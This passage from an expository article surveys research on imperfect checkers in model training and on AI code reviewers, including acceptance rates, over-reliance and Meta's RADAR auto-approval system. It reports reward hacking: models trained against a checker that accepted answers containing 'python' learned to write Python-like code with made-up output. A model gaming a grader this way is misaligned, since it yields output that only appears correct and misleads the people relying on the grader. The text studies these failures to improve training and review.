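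The two kinds of error count equally in J, but accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones in one training experiment. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the experiment, in which Rad and colleagues trained models to write code with J held at 0.3. The models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

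The difference can be much larger when the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common equation format, the models learned to avoid it and eventually scored about as well as they would have without the fault.

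Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with a perfect checker reached a final score of 85.6%. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", learning stalled and the final score was 64.3%. When the word was "python", the models began writing Python-like code with made-up output, and their final score was 0.6%. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because training taught the model to produce more of the kind the checker accepted.

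Rejecting right answers also harms training. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which correcting these rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also note that learning can stall when a checker rejects right answers across a whole domain.

Random errors seem to matter much less. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers. Reversing the results for 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. They say their test with unequal error rates can't show whether precision or recall matters more.

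Gupta and Joshi list the choice between missed bugs and false claims among the field's open disagreements. In this research, a checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so advice to "prioritize precision" means accepting fewer wrong answers. For a critic, that means missing fewer bugs, even if it makes more false claims. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

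### The unknown balance for human raters

The argument for over-sensitive checks is weaker in RLHF, where raters compare answers. A rater who believes a false claim that a correct program has a bug may pick a buggy one over it, and training then rewards the bad answer.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know which balance between false claims and bug detection would be best for RLHF. Testing each balance would have required a separate round of ratings and training, which they considered too expensive.

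The experiments by Egashira and colleagues also support their concern that critics may bias the ratings in consistent ways. If raters rely on a critic that always overlooks the same unsafe way of checking a file path, a model can learn to use that method every time.

### One checker for both jobs

Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and deployed review may fail in both. A model trained against an over-sensitive checker may become overly cautious or adopt stylized writing that frustrates users. For example, if the checker flags all code that lacks error handling, the model may learn to add error handling to every line, even those that cannot fail.

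A checker tuned for developers would cause a different problem in training: it leaves out bugs it is unsure about to avoid wasting people's time, so programs with those bugs would receive full reward. OpenAI treats review for developers as a separate training task, although the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. OpenAI also monitors how well the reviewer grades code written by Codex.

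### What acceptance rates measure

When OpenAI's reviewer comments on a change inside the company, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself in the cloud, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% for pull requests by people. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may be less inclined to revise code they did not write.

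None of these figures is the reviewer's precision, because reviewers with different precision can have the same acceptance rate. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments. If 60 are right, and authors act on 45 of those and 8 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 53% and the precision is 60%. If 85 are right, and authors act on 50 of those and 3 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate is still 53%, but the precision is 85%.

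Acceptance rates also depend on what counts as acceptance. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied about 54,700 comments by AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. Project members marked about 71% of them as resolved, but they can also do that to dismiss a comment. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) used a stricter definition for CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and counted a review as accepted if developers changed the code or opened a ticket to deal with the problem later. Developers accepted 36.4% of its reviews by this definition, and rejected 35.8% of its reviews about functional defects as invalid.

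The strongest predictor of resolution in the Cynthia study was a code suggestion in the comment. Long and complex comments were resolved less often. A wrong comment with a convenient fix might therefore be more likely to be resolved than a correct one that takes an hour to understand. In the 470 discussions of unresolved comments that the researchers read, the most common reasons for not resolving them were incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices. But more than 90% of the unresolved comments had no reply, so nobody recorded why the developers had left them.

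Even a change to the line a reviewer commented on does not show that the author fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The first edit only reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated but fixes nothing. The second makes the function reject negative numbers, but it still accepts zero. The third fixes the function completely, and the fourth breaks it again by changing a different part of the program.

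Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. When the problem was still there, the rule marked the comment as resolved 72.9% of the time. The revision histories were artificial and the programs small, so this figure does not show how often this mistake occurs in real projects.

Acceptance rates also don't measure recall, because a missed bug produces no comment to accept. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which is more relevant evidence. They don't give a figure, and they don't compare AI-reviewed changes with similar ones that had no AI review, so other improvements at the company could explain the trend.

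### Relying on a clean review

A deployed reviewer that favors precision will leave some real bugs unreported, and developers may take the lack of comments as a sign that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that OpenAI was starting to see people rely on the reviewer to verify their code, although its monitoring suggested that over-reliance was not yet prominent.

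Researchers who study automation say a person makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the tool's incorrect advice. A person filtering the critic's comments can correct false claims by reading those comments, but must read the code itself to catch bugs the critic missed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes have a serious bug. The AI reviewer catches 50 of these bugs, and people who read every change carefully catch half of the rest, so 25 get through. If people instead approve, without reading, every change in which the AI finds no problems, 50 bugs get through. People reviewing everything without the AI would also let 50 through, assuming they catch half the bugs.

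Developers trust a reviewer more when it is set to avoid false alarms, but that setting also makes a clean review weaker evidence that a change has no serious bug. In this example, if the reviewer raises no false alarms, about 5% of the changes it passes have a serious bug. If it caught 80 of the 100 bugs, that share would be about 2%, even with false alarms on 100 good changes. A team that wants to approve changes based on clean reviews may therefore need a more sensitive setting than a team that only wants useful comments.

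### Deciding which changes people review

Some companies now let certain code changes skip human review. Meta's RADAR is the best documented of these systems. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

The cost test for a comment has a counterpart here. A human review is worth its cost if

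chance of an incident × chance the reviewer prevents it × cost of the incident > cost of the review.

If a review costs 30, an incident costs 10,000 and a reviewer would prevent 30% of incidents, review is worth its cost for any change with more than a 1% chance of causing an incident. This calculation leaves out other benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code among the team. Adams and colleagues say this knowledge sharing could suffer as automation expands.

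RADAR estimates the first of these quantities with a machine-learning model that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify for automated review. For changes written by AI, the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they come from an approved source with a good safety record. Individual parts of the company can set their own limits.

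A change written by AI must then pass two other checks. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source projects and code subject to financial reporting controls. An AI reviewer reads the change and must rate its confidence that every part is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. If it finds any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, the change goes to a person. Approved changes go into the product after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

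RADAR's AI reviewer balances false alarms and missed bugs differently from one that writes comments for developers. A false alarm only sends a change to a person, who would have reviewed it anyway without RADAR, while a missed bug may reach users without anyone having read the code. It therefore makes sense for the reviewer to be over-sensitive, much like a check used in training.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 into Meta's code. Developers reversed these changes at one third the rate of other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

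RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these comparisons do not show that automated review is safer than human review. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of those that cause incidents. Before any review, a change in that group is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it.

Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say safety did not decline. But they don't separate the incident and reversal rates for RADAR's changes before and after the switch, so readers can't check this. A better test would randomly assign some eligible changes to human review and compare the results.

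Experts at Meta examined the incidents that RADAR's changes caused, and they seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the paper's wording is ambiguous. If that is right, skipping human review on these changes added few missed bugs. We could infer little from this about riskier changes, which people still review.

InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the project's maintainers. Anthropic's Claude Code team looks for the least human review time that does not increase reversals or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Both measures count only problems that somebody has noticed, so an undiscovered security hole would appear in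 neither.
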